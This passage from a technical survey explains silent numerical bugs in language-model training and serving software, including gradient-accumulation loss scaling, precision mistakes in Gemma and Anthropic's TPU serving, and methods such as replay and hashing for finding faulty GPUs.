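In the same experiments, correction also brought training on Qwen3-1.7B close to the VeXact result, by capping the ratio for each token and rejecting answers with a large total mismatch. But without an exact run for comparison, developers must choose the limits largely by trial and error. IsoExec's exact run did not meaningfully improve reward over the standard system, but it lasted only 50 steps. The two collapses with known timing, at Thinking Machines and in the VeXact test, began much later.

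*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run that left a small numerical gap between the generator and the trainer. Its developers used one set of weights for both, calculated the final scores in float32, and made the trainer reuse the experts that the generator had chosen. They did not constrain data from outdated weights.

Qi and colleagues point out that correction improves the model as the trainer computes it, but users receive answers from the inference program. Exact agreement closes this gap only if the servers that answer users also run the same kernels. Qi and colleagues estimate that common corrections add about 25% to the cost of training, similar to IsoExec's overhead.

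Exact arithmetic doesn't help with outdated weights. Many large systems let the generator keep producing answers while the trainer updates the model, so the two compute different probabilities even with identical kernels. Li and colleagues compared the effects of mismatched arithmetic and outdated weights by training a model with 600 million weights for 40 steps. When the generator used rough 8-bit arithmetic, the uncorrected model scored 26.4% on new problems, against 46.5% for one trained without the mismatch. *Score centering*, which subtracts the average bias (0.02 in the two-token example), brought the score back to 46.5%. When the generator kept its original weights throughout, score centering reached only 12.2%, while combining it with importance weighting gave 32.0%. A system that trains on answers from outdated weights may therefore need a correction even if its arithmetic matches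 exactly.

Exact agreement also helps with debugging, because any difference between the two programs then reveals a bug, a changed setting or a defective chip.

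## Numerical bugs in training and serving software that degrade models without an error

Repeating a step on another machine can't reveal a bug in the code, because both machines run the same code. If a program divides a total by 80 instead of 100, a thousand healthy GPUs will all return a result that is 25% too high. Engineers can find such a bug only by comparing the program with something that doesn't share it, such as a separate implementation or a mathematical rule that the correct answer must obey.

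### Averaging the averages

One such mistake remained for years in software that many developers used to train language models. It concerned *gradient accumulation*, a way to train with large batches on GPUs that have little memory. To train on a batch of 32 texts, for example, the program processes four at a time, adds up the gradients from the eight *micro-batches*, and then updates the weights once. Apart from rounding, the update should match that of the full batch, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

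The loss for a batch is the total loss divided by the number of tokens the model had to predict. Many programs did this division separately for each micro-batch and then averaged the results, which is correct only if every micro-batch has the same number of tokens. Here is a case where it goes wrong:

| Micro-batch | Tokens | Total loss | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
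| Second | 90 | 90 | 1.0 |
| Both together | 100 | 110 | 1.1 |

The average of 2.0 and 1.0 is 1.5, but the correct loss is 1.1.

The mistake changes the training as well as the reported number. In the correct calculation, every token has a weight of 1/100. In the average of averages, a token in the first micro-batch has a weight of 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20, and one in the second has 1/2 × 1/90 = 1/180. Each token in the short micro-batch therefore has nine times as much weight in the gradient as a token in the long one.

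For G micro-batches, where micro-batch k has mₖ tokens and an average loss of aₖ, the two calculations are:

- correct loss = (m₁a₁ + … + m_G·a_G) / (m₁ + … + m_G)
- average of averages = (a₁ + … + a_G) / G

The average of the micro-batch averages exceeds the average over all tokens by −cov(m, a) / mean(m), where m is the number of tokens in a micro-batch, a is its average loss per token, and cov is the covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise together. In the example, the covariance is −20 and the mean number of tokens is 50, so the gap is 0.4. The average of averages is too high when short micro-batches have higher loss per token than long ones, and too low when they have lower loss per token.

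Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), from a company that makes software for fine-tuning, gives a proof for a small case that the mistake always raises the loss. The proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, regardless of length. Without that assumption, the mistake can lower the loss. If the ten tokens in the example had a total loss of 5, the average of averages would be 0.75, below the correct loss of 0.95.

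In Unsloth's experiments, the mistake raised the loss. The company trained with 16 texts per update, split into micro-batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 texts, and the loss was higher when there were more micro-batches. This would make sense if short texts are harder to predict per token, which is plausible because they give the model less context.

Unsloth credits Zhaofeng Wu with finding the problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with finding it again in October 2024. Researchers saw the same gap when they added the gradients in float32, which was evidence against the then-popular theory that rounding errors in the repeated additions caused it. When Unsloth later removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves for all five ways of splitting the batch coincided, which showed that the division caused the gap.

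Unsloth also compared the trained weights with those from full-batch training. The distance between them grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of micro-batches rose, while rounding alone accounted for 0.0068. The company says its fix cut the discrepancy more than tenfold, which seems inconsistent with its own figures, since a drop from 0.0286 to the rounding error would be only fourfold.

Neither Unsloth nor Hugging Face, whose library many of the affected programs used, compared the test scores of models trained with and without the mistake, so its effect on finished models is unknown. Fine-tuning on questions and answers of different lengths is much more exposed to the mistake than the initial training on large amounts of text. Developers commonly pack that text into sequences of equal length, so every micro-batch has the same number of tokens and the two calculations agree. Unsloth's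 claim that the mistake harmed everyone's training, including this initial training, is therefore too broad.

### What the fix changed, and what broke afterwards

Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) traces the mistake to Transformers, its open-source library of language models. Each model's default loss function averaged the loss over the tokens it had just processed. The library's training program, Trainer, and many other training programs called this function once per micro-batch. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) reports that most training frameworks were affected.

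The corrected function sums the losses, then divides by the total number of tokens in all the micro-batches, so the program must count those tokens before it computes the first gradient. Hugging Face changed the code within a day of Unsloth's post and also let users supply their own loss functions. It said the old behaviour had lasted because it was a default that users were supposed to replace.

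The same mistake can occur when many GPUs train together. If each GPU averages over its own tokens and the all-reduce then averages those averages, a GPU with short texts has too much influence. The blog post *loss reduction* adds that developers sometimes choose between the two formulas deliberately. The average of averages gives long and short answers equal weight, which in reinforcement learning can mean that the model isn't punished enough for long stretches of gibberish. Averaging per answer is a bug only if the developer meant to average per token, which is what matching the full batch requires.

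Programs can also easily miscount the tokens when averaging the loss. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it makes no prediction for the first token of a text. Two texts of ten tokens each therefore give 18 predictions, and a program that divides the total loss by 20 makes the average 10% too low. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* now specifies a count that leaves out these first tokens.

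Loss-scaling mistakes kept appearing after the fix. In the forum thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of Transformers 4.46.1 reported a much larger loss with gradient accumulation than without it. A later mistake made the loss too small. According to the developer mmathew23, who corrected it in Unsloth's software, Transformers 4.57 changed a setting for the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models, and the loss was then divided twice by the number of micro-batches. With four micro-batches, the result is 1/16 of the total loss instead of 1/4.

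Dividing twice may do little harm to the model. If every gradient is four times too small, Adam's m and √v both shrink by a factor of four, so the update m/√v stays almost the same. However, smaller gradients are less likely to exceed the gradient clipping limit. The clearest symptom is that the training loss no longer matches the loss on separate test data.

*Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* describes a more harmful version of the bug in DeepSpeed, a library for training on many GPUs. Some programs run the model twice, once through the library and once directly, and combine the two losses. DeepSpeed divided the gradient from the first run by the number of micro-batches, but not the gradient from the second. With four micro-batches, the second gradient counted four times as much as it should have. Adam can't cancel this error because the error changes the balance between two parts of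 the same gradient.

### Gemma and the precision of constants

In 2024 Daniel Han, a co-founder of Unsloth, reported several numerical mistakes in software for running and training Gemma, Google's family of open models. Two of the mistakes came from rounding.

Gemma multiplies each token's vector by the square root of the number of entries in the vector. In Gemma 7B, each vector has 3,072 entries, and the square root is 55.4256. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart, so the nearest one is 55.5, which is 0.13% too high. Google's own code rounded the factor this way, and the model's weights were trained with 55.5. Software that used the more exact value was therefore wrong for this model. Hugging Face's Gemma code now deliberately rounds the factor to 55.5.

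The other mistake affected long texts. Gemma marks a token's position by rotating its attention queries and keys through angles proportional to the position. A program that computes these angles in bfloat16 first rounds the position, so 257 becomes 256, as in the first section. Between 4,096 and 8,192, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 32, so about 32 neighbouring tokens receive the same position and the model cannot distinguish their order. Computing the angles in float32 avoids this, because float32 represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly.

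Storing token positions in bfloat16 causes errors that tests on short sequences can't reveal, because the format represents every integer up to 256 exactly. Comparing GPUs doesn't help either, because they all round 257 to 256.

Other developers have since adopted similar precautions. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models, the larger of which has about 226 billion weights and trained on 6,144 GPUs. After the larger model's training proved unstable, the company reviewed its numerical settings. Its software now adds gradients from different GPUs in float32 wherever the sum is sensitive to rounding, including one sum near the model's output layer, although most other calculations use bfloat16. It also restarts the position count at the beginning of each document, which keeps the position numbers used to compute rotation angles small.

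### Arrays too large for a 32-bit counter

The PyTorch bug on Apple computers described in the earlier section on benchmarks comes from a 32-bit counter overflowing, not from rounding. Such a counter can take 2³² values, about 4.3 billion, before it starts again at zero. A program that uses one to index a larger array will read or write the wrong places.

Niimi couldn't inspect Apple's closed-source kernels, so he inferred their behavior from their outputs. He filled the inputs with numbers that encoded their own positions, so that a wrong output showed which entries had produced it. When an ordinary input exceeded 2³² entries, the results were correct up to that point, and every later result matched a calculation that had returned to the start of the input. When the output exceeded 2³² entries and one input was a *transposed view*, a matrix that the program reads with its rows and columns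 swapped without moving it in memory, the whole output was wrong and matched a calculation that ignored the swap. Niimi notes that these matches show what the wrong values equal, not which line of code is responsible.

Ordinary workloads can reach this size. An attention layer that stores its scores needs one number for each pair of tokens in each of its parallel parts, called *heads*. With 32 heads and texts of 4,096 tokens, that is 32 × 4,096 × 4,096, or about 537 million numbers per text. Eight texts need exactly 2³² numbers, and a ninth exceeds the limit.

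Every PyTorch release that Niimi tested, from 2.4.1 to 2.14.0, had the fault. On macOS 14, the same multiplication stopped with an error when its output was too large. After an upgrade to macOS 27 on the same machine, it finished but returned wrong numbers. In some cases the forward pass was correct and only the gradients were wrong, so a developer who checked only the model's answers would miss the fault. The same tests on an NVIDIA A100 gave correct results in all 2,530 runs.

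PyTorch's developers have known since 2022 that operations on Apple computers can fail at this size, but their test machines don't have enough memory for such arrays. A float32 array with 2³² entries takes 17 GB. Niimi's remedy is a guard that stops the program whenever an operation would use an array that large.

On Apple hardware, memory layout as well as size can trigger silent errors. Blockchain.News' *PyTorch MPS Backend Bug* (2025) describes an investigation by Elana Pearl, who traced a strange loss curve to the operation addcmul_. It multiplies two lists of numbers and adds the result to a third, but it silently failed if the third list did not occupy one continuous block of memory. PyTorch's Adam optimizer uses this operation to update v, its running average of squared gradients, so a failure can distort the updates of some weights while others train normally.

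### The torch.sum fault in GPT-4.5 training

Some software bugs come and go like hardware faults. OpenAI staff described one in a video about training GPT-4.5, a large model released in 2025. According to quotations in *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on the video, the bug crashed the program about once every hundred or thousand steps, which the engineers found "very easy to dismiss". They investigated it anyway, as a matter of discipline.

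While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's team listed possible causes of a bug and voted on them. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations, records that the true cause, a simple summation in PyTorch, got the fewest votes. OpenAI mostly used its own kernels, written in the GPU language Triton, but fell back on PyTorch's operations in rare cases where speed didn't matter. An engineer reading through the code noticed that one of these fallbacks led to a code path that most PyTorch users never reach. Fixing the bug also resolved several other problems whose symptoms had seemed unrelated.

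The function was torch.sum, which adds a list of numbers. TIMEWELL, a secondary account, says the fault occurred only with certain data and made the program access the wrong memory. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* says the bug led to "silent correctness failures", while the engineers' published quotations mention only crashes. A wrong memory address can cause either, as in the fault-injection experiments on inference. The case is good evidence of how such a bug can go unnoticed, but none of these accounts reports a measured effect on the finished model, so it is weak evidence of how much harm the bug does.

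Engineers naturally suspect a defective GPU when a huge training run crashes intermittently. The location of the errors can help them tell a hardware fault from a software bug. Errors from a defective GPU keep occurring on the same machine, whereas a bug that depends on the data should appear on whichever machine receives that data. OpenAI's staff said that they had built systems to distinguish hardware faults and corruption from mistakes in their own code, including *races*, in which the result depends on which of two threads finishes first.

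### Anthropic's TPU errors and the missing token

Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes three bugs in the systems that serve its Claude models. Two were numerical faults, and the third sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs, but the numerical faults affected only the TPU servers.

The first bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration. A feature meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some of the code Claude wrote had obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. The company now tests for unexpected characters before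 it deploys new software.

The second fault grew out of an earlier mismatch between number formats. Claude usually draws its next token at random from the most likely candidates, keeping only as many as it needs to reach a total probability such as 0.99. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU program occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The program computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, had moved some steps to float32 because they ran faster in that format. As a result, the steps sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable.

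Comparing probabilities held at different precisions can remove the most likely token. Suppose that token's probability is 0.3012, which bfloat16 stores as 0.3008. One step finds the highest probability in float32 and gets 0.3012. The next step keeps only tokens whose stored probability is at least 0.3012, so it removes the most likely token.

Anthropic added a workaround in December. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the token-selection code to remove the disagreement and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a worse bug. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the program used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. Anthropic found that a compiler error sometimes made this method return completely wrong results on TPUs, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

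Dropping the most likely token can seriously degrade a model's output. If a model assigns the right word a probability of 97% and the program drops it, the next word has to come from those that shared the remaining 3%. The software raises no error, so the bug may go unnoticed unless a user reports the bad output.

The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after the faulty one, and on whether the engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. The engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. They exposed the compiler error with a short program that gave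 correct results on a CPU and wrong ones on a TPU.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and tried new software on a small group of users first, but neither step caught the bugs. The company says that benchmark scores barely changed because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. The bugs also affected different platforms at different rates, which made the complaints look random. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the faulty conversations unless users had reported them.

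Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens and moved more of the calculation to float32, accepting a small loss of speed. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and planned to run quality checks continuously on the servers that answer users.

### Finding a mistake that every machine shares

Comparison with an independent implementation exposed several of these bugs. The main difficulty is deciding how large a difference rounding can explain. Niimi computed each matrix product again on a CPU in a 64-bit format and measured the error of each matrix as

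error = largest difference between the two results ÷ largest number in the 64-bit result

He first ran small multiplications that he knew to be safe, then counted a result as wrong if its error was more than ten times the largest error in those runs. The limit was at least one millionth for float32 and one thousandth for float16. The faulty results had errors above 1, so they were easy to identify.

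Gemma's rounded factor would be harder to catch this way, because its error is only 0.13%, and rounding a single number to bfloat16 can cause an error of up to 0.39%. Ordinary rounding errors mostly cancel in an average, but the error from a wrong factor does not, so comparing the average size of thousands of numbers can reveal a bias that comparing individual numbers would miss.

Researchers have built tools that automate such comparisons. Niimi lists CRADLE, which runs one model on several numerical libraries and flags inconsistent outputs, and FreeFuzz, which collects examples of library functions from documentation and compares their results on CPUs and GPUs. These tools use small inputs to test many functions quickly, so they would miss a fault that appears only above 4.3 billion entries. Comparison also can't reveal a mistake that the reference shares. In the gradient-accumulation example,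 two training programs that used Transformers' default loss would have agreed on 1.5.

Checking *invariants*, rules that must hold in any correct run, doesn't require a second implementation. In gradient accumulation, splitting a batch differently must not change the loss or the gradient beyond rounding. In matrix multiplication, one large batch must give the same results as the same inputs in smaller pieces, and Niimi used this rule to expose the corrupted sentiment classifier. In data-parallel training, all copies of the weights must be identical after each update, but checking this would not have caught any of the scaling mistakes above, because every copy receives the same wrong gradient.

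*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrainCheck, a tool that records the behaviour of working training programs, automatically infers invariants (rules that always held in those programs), and checks them while a new program runs. In a test on 20 reproduced real-world silent training errors, TrainCheck detected 18 within a single training step. It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries. Because the rules come from existing programs, TrainCheck could miss a mistake that all those programs share.

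Checks on the loss are easy to run but less specific. An untrained model should give every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so its first loss should be close to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. For Poolside's vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, that is about 11.5. A starting loss of 2.9 would suggest that the program had divided the loss by four one extra time. A gap between training loss and test loss pointed to the double division in Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3.

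Small errors are harder to see in a loss curve because the loss fluctuates anyway. One member of OpenAI's team estimated that about half of the alarming signs in the GPT-4.5 run turned out to be harmless, and thought a lower share would mean the team wasn't watching closely enough.

Repeating a calculation can still expose software bugs whose results vary. Lei and colleagues, for example, caught a framework bug with AEGIS because two computations of the same result disagreed. The same check would have missed a mistake like the gradient-accumulation bug, since both computations would have returned the same wrong answer.

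## Finding the faulty chip: screening tests and replay

Engineers find a defective chip by comparing the results of the same program on different machines. They can run calculations with known answers on every machine, or wait until a training run goes wrong, then repeat part of it and look for the machine whose results differ.

### Testing a whole fleet

Fleetscanner and Ripple are two of the three tools Meta uses to find silent faults in its servers. Fleetscanner tests machines that are out of service for a firmware upgrade or a repair, and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. It runs calculations with known results, and Meta isolates any machine that returns a wrong result. Ripple tests machines while they do live work. Each test takes milliseconds to seconds, so Ripple covers the fleet in days.

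The technology news site VentureBeat reported Meta's comparison of the two tools after three years of use. For one family of defects, Fleetscanner covered 93%, including 23% that Ripple could not reach, and Ripple covered 7% that Fleetscanner missed, so both tools covered the remaining 70%. Because these shares add up to 100%, they are probably percentages of the defects that at least one tool found, which would leave out any defect that neither can detect. Ripple reached 70% coverage in 15 days, while Fleetscanner took six months. Fleetscanner currently makes three or four passes over the fleet in six months, so a single pass probably misses many defects that a later one catches.

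No set of tests can cover every input. There are 2⁶⁴ pairs of float32 numbers, and an arithmetic unit that multiplied a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Whether a fault appears also depends on the chip's operating conditions and age, so Meta recommends frequent tests with varied values throughout a machine's life.

Hardware Sentinel analyses the exceptions that occur when programs fail, rather than running tests, and looks for anomalies tied to one processor core. A software bug should cause failures wherever the program runs, whereas failures in unrelated programs on a single core suggest that the core is faulty. Meta says that Hardware Sentinel outperforms its testing-based methods by 41%, but does not say what it measured. The tool can work only when a fault makes a program fail. The processor that computed 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 made a program skip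 files without any error, so the tool would not have detected the fault from that incident alone.

The approach does not transfer well to GPUs. When Zheng and colleagues applied it to ByteDance's defective GPUs, it flagged 17.5% of them. They write that by the time a GPU's logs look abnormal, it is already too late.

### Why GPU diagnostics catch 70% in one study and 25% in another

A test's *recall* is the share of truly faulty devices that it flags. Three teams at ByteDance measured the recall of GPU tests and got very different results. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, put NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics at 70%. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostics on the eight faulty machines described earlier and caught two. Zheng's team tried several tools, including GPU-Burn, a stress test, and PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs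 on which errors are most likely to reach the output:

| Study | Test | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | NVIDIA's diagnostics | 70% |
| Lei and colleagues | Vendor's diagnostics | 25% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Hardware tools | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPU-Burn | 20% |
| Zheng and colleagues | PEPPA-X | 37.5% |

Lei's team attributes its low figure to the stress tests that all eight machines had passed before entering service, which had already removed the easily found faults. Suppose 100 GPUs in a new shipment are faulty, and a test catches 70 while the other 30 enter service. If engineers later repeat the test on those 30, it will catch only the GPUs that have deteriorated or happen to make an error this time, so its recall will be far below 70%.

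Chance is a less likely explanation, because a test with a true recall of 70% would catch two or fewer of eight faulty machines only about 1% of the time. Earlier screening may also explain Zheng's low figures, since the team found many of its faulty GPUs only after they had disrupted training. If so, an operator should expect the higher recall when first testing new machines and the lower recall when retesting machines already in service.

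The tests are also slow and can cause problems. Lei and colleagues say that a thorough diagnostic run takes several hours per GPU, and Wan's team once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines causing a fault that affected only certain number formats. Diagnostics sometimes flagged healthy machines, which ByteDance then needlessly removed from training. In one case, NVIDIA's tool removed a lock on the GPUs' clock frequency, which slowed the training job until engineers found the cause.

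A longer test helps only if the fault appears often enough. If a defective GPU makes an error in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing at least one error in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

On the GPU where one nanoGPT run in 50 went wrong, ten runs would have only an 18% chance of showing an error, and engineers would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance. For a fault that appears once in 100 million repetitions, they would need about 300 million repetitions for the same chance. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a fixed-length stress test is not a reliable way to accept or reject a GPU. They advise operators to save the exact workload that raised the alarm and rerun it.

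### Repeating a suspicious step

Google developed this method for its TPUs. *Gemini* (2023) reports that during the training of Gemini 1.0, the company repeated calculations exactly to isolate wrong ones, ran corruption scanners on idle machines, and kept spare machines ready to take over. Even so, finding a faulty machine during a large run could take many hours, during which training stopped. Engineers then had to redo many steps that might have been corrupted.

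Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs and used replay to find faulty chips faster. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the system immediately repeats any step with suspicious metrics and compares checksums of the intermediate results on each device. The earliest mismatch identifies the source. For example, if the checksums first differ at layer 5 on TPU 300, that chip is the source, even though devices that later receive its output will also show mismatches.

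Zheng and colleagues point out that Google has not published the details, and two limits depend on them. If a chip makes the same mistake every time, the repeat will produce the same checksum, so the comparison will miss the fault unless another chip also does the calculation. An error too small to make the metrics look suspicious does not trigger a repeat. In Zheng's comparison, watching the loss and the gradient norm would have flagged only 25% of the defective GPUs.

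### Making training repeatable

Replay requires healthy machines to produce bit-identical results, so ByteDance keeps the order of every addition the same for SDCHunter, the diagnosis system that Zheng's team built. Training still shuffles data and draws random numbers, but the software saves the random seeds so that a replay draws the same numbers.

Making the kernels deterministic takes more work. ByteDance turns on every deterministic setting in PyTorch and its libraries, and turns off automatic selection of the fastest matrix-multiplication kernel. It also forces atomic adds into a fixed order. For mixture-of-experts layers, where token routing depends on the data, it rewrote the kernels so that thread timing cannot change the result. SDCHunter also records the order of messages between GPUs and reproduces it during replay.

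ByteDance keeps these settings on during ordinary training. If it enabled them only for a replay, the GPU might run different kernels from those in the original run, and the fault might not appear.

Zheng and colleagues found that deterministic execution lengthened each training step by less than 0.01%, or less than 13 minutes over a 90-day run. Debugging took 70% less time, because engineers could tell within a few repeated steps whether a problem came from the data, the model, a kernel or a chip. The slowdown figure excludes the labour of rewriting kernels, and companies with other software may lose more speed. Salpekar and colleagues, for example, switch off fast-attention optimizations in their deterministic test at Meta.

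### Narrowing thousands of machines to one

Even with repeatable training, engineers have to decide which machines to compare. Meta describes a binary search in which engineers run short training jobs on smaller and smaller parts of a cluster until they isolate the machine that produces NaNs. This takes 11 rounds for 2,000 servers. Meta warns that the search works only if the fault recurs. If the fault had a 90% chance of appearing in each round, it would appear in all 11 only 31% of the time.

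ByteRobust, the system that Wan's team built, needs two rounds of tests. It divides the machines into groups in two different ways, and each group repeats a reduced version of the training job. The paper's example has 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, of which number 13 is faulty:

| Round | How ByteRobust forms groups | Group that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four neighbouring machines | 12, 13, 14, 15 |
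| 2 | Every sixth machine | 1, 7, 13, 19 |

Only machine 13 belongs to both failing groups. With m machines per group, machine x's group number in the first round is x/m rounded down, and in the second round it is the remainder when x is divided by the number of groups.

This shortcut assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is the usual case. If machine 20 were also faulty, the failing groups would overlap at machines 13, 14 and 20, and the engineers would also suspect a healthy machine.

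ByteRobust uses this replay as a last resort. After a NaN, it first runs the vendor's diagnostics and a test in which every machine performs one training step on a small model with fixed weights and inputs. If the results agree bit for bit, it restarts the job, then undoes recent code changes, and finally runs the replay. Across 19 training jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, 1.23% of failures needed the replay. Recovery from a NaN took 71 minutes on average and at most two hours.

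The replayed job keeps the original way of splitting the model between machines but has fewer layers, so some of the original calculations are missing. Rare faults raise a bigger problem, because each group must run long enough to fail. Zheng's team estimated what replay of this kind would cost, as a share of the compute for the whole training run:

| How often the fault visibly changes the loss | Compute needed to find it |
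|---|---|
| 1 in 10 steps | 0.29% |
| 1 in 100 steps | 2.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 steps | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 steps | 290% |

For the rarest fault in the table, finding one bad GPU would take as much computing as training almost three models.

### How SDCHunter finds one GPU

SDCHunter compares intermediate numbers, so it does not need to wait for the loss to change. It works on a cluster that holds many copies of the model. Each copy runs on a group of GPUs and is divided into *pipeline stages*, successive blocks of layers on different machines. SDCHunter splits the groups into two halves and gives both halves the same training data. Each group A in one half then has a twin, A′, in the other, and healthy twins compute exactly the same numbers.

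SDCHunter computes a *hash* of the results each stage passes to the next, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any bit of the data does. If the twins' hashes match after stage 1 and differ after stage 2, the fault lies in stage 2 of one twin. A third copy on spare machines can show which twin is wrong. ByteDance removes the suspect machines and resumes training from the last verified checkpoint.

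This phase replays fewer than 100 steps. Salpekar's team reports that normal steps in its large jobs take about 20 seconds. At that speed, 100 steps take 33 minutes, so ByteDance's claim that training resumes within an hour is plausible. The hashing slowed training by 1.1% to 3.9% in tests with models of 50 billion and 150 billion weights on 128 and 512 GPUs, which the team summarizes as 3%. While both halves of the cluster process the same data, training also covers half as many new examples. That is acceptable for a short replay, but a permanent check would use a great deal of extra compute.

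SDCHunter then finds the exact GPU while the main job continues on other machines. It repeats the bad step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, hashes every intermediate result, and compares the two lists in order:

| Result (illustrative) | Healthy group | Suspect group |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 11 | 4F2A | 4F2A |
| Feed-forward output, layer 11 | 91C7 | **0B3E** |
| Attention output, layer 12 | D850 | **6A19** |

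The feed-forward layer produced the first mismatch, so the fault occurred there and caused the error in layer 12. Because the training framework tracks which GPU computed each result, engineers can trace the mismatch to one device. They then rerun the saved workload on that device until the error recurs. The search used to take days, but ByteDance says this now takes under an hour.

The comparison only works if at least one copy is healthy. If every copy made the same mistake, as with many software bugs, the hashes would agree. Matching hashes still give engineers a reason to look for such a bug or a problem in the data.

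ByteDance had identified 40 defective GPUs with SDCHunter when the paper was written. Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter detected 100% of the defective GPUs in their comparison, while hardware tools detected 30%. The 100% figure probably overstates SDCHunter's recall. The percentages in the comparison include 17.5% and 37.5%, and the smallest sample that could produce them all is 40 GPUs. If the sample was the 40 GPUs that SDCHunter had already found, it was certain to score 100%, because any GPU it had missed would not have been in the test.

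In a separate, more informative experiment, the researchers deliberately altered values. SDCHunter caught 91% of the faults, after three steps on average, while monitoring the loss caught 16%, after 127 steps. In production, however, SDCHunter starts only after a visible problem appears, so it is limited by whatever check detects that problem.

The rarest fault among the 40 GPUs appeared once in 100 million replays. If a replay means a full training step, a 100-step search would catch that fault about once in a million attempts. Either each step repeats the faulty calculation a very large number of times, or engineers found that GPU by a luckier route, and the paper does not resolve which.

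### When closer inspection hides the fault

SDCHunter checks a few points first and every result later because detailed inspection is slow. Zheng and colleagues measured the cost of hashing at four levels of detail:

| Where the software computes hashes | Extra time | What engineers can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | Nothing |
| At communication between GPUs | 4.3% | The GPU |
| After each layer | 36.6% | The GPU and, in part, the kernel |
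| After each kernel | 683.9% | The GPU, the kernel and the exact result |

At the finest level, a step takes almost eight times as long. A fault that normally appears once in three hours of training would then take nearly a day to appear, and the whole cluster would be occupied while engineers waited. Using that level on only one suspect group leaves the other machines free to train.

Detailed inspection can also change the errors it is meant to find. The team added heavy monitoring to two GPUs known to make errors in matrix multiplication, and their error rates fell. The extra work probably changed the timing of the calculations enough to avoid some errors. The monitored runs also produced NaNs that had not occurred before, which confused the diagnosis. Amazon's researchers had seen a similar drop in errors when they compared every layer.

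A clean result under heavy monitoring is therefore weak evidence that a GPU is healthy. SDCHunter reduces the risk of hiding a fault by keeping the original model, data, kernels and communication order, and by adding only light checks in its first phase. Its second phase hashes everything, which could still suppress a fault that depends on timing.

### Checks that need no alarm

Engineers usually start a replay after they see a symptom, but they can also check for faulty machines on a schedule. Meta developed its test for single servers as a result of the 32,000-GPU job described earlier, in which 32 neighbouring weights jumped by more than ten million. Engineers found the faulty server by working out which machine held those weights.

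One screening test trains a model on a single server for a fixed number of steps, with the same data and deterministic kernels each time, and saves a checkpoint. Engineers compare the checkpoints from many runs to find any that differ. This catches errors that never produce a NaN, and it doesn't occupy a cluster. However, if the usual attention kernel doesn't run because the fast-attention optimizations are off, the test will miss faults that only that kernel triggers. Three of the eight faulty machines in Lei's study failed in FlashAttention. A single server also can't reproduce the communication of a full training job.

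Lei's team periodically ran identical deterministic jobs on whole clusters as an independent check on its detection system. The losses stayed aligned across runs, which gave the team some confidence that few faulty GPUs remained. But a fault that appears only for certain input values can go undetected no matter how many times the same job is repeated.

During training, Poolside periodically hashes the weights in every copy of the model to check that the copies are still bitwise identical. In one run, the company identified a machine whose wrong arithmetic had pushed the gradient norm to about one million. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, because the numbers passing through the model were smaller. Poolside removed it and let training continue through a short correction period.

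The check misses gradient errors made before the all-reduce, because they reach every copy equally. It can detect errors that occur afterwards, while each copy updates its own weights. It probably suits Poolside better than most developers, because the company uses an optimizer called Muon, which multiplies matrices during the update, so a faulty matrix unit could make the copies differ.

The same hashes exposed software bugs. Some of Muon's kernels were nondeterministic, and Poolside replaced them with deterministic ones. The program that saves checkpoints had also converted the optimizer's averaging factors to 64-bit numbers in one copy of the model, while the other copies kept 32-bit ones. A factor of 0.9 is stored as about 0.89999998 in 32 bits, so the copies slowly diverged even though the hardware was healthy.

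## Checking the arithmetic as it runs: checksums and redundant execution

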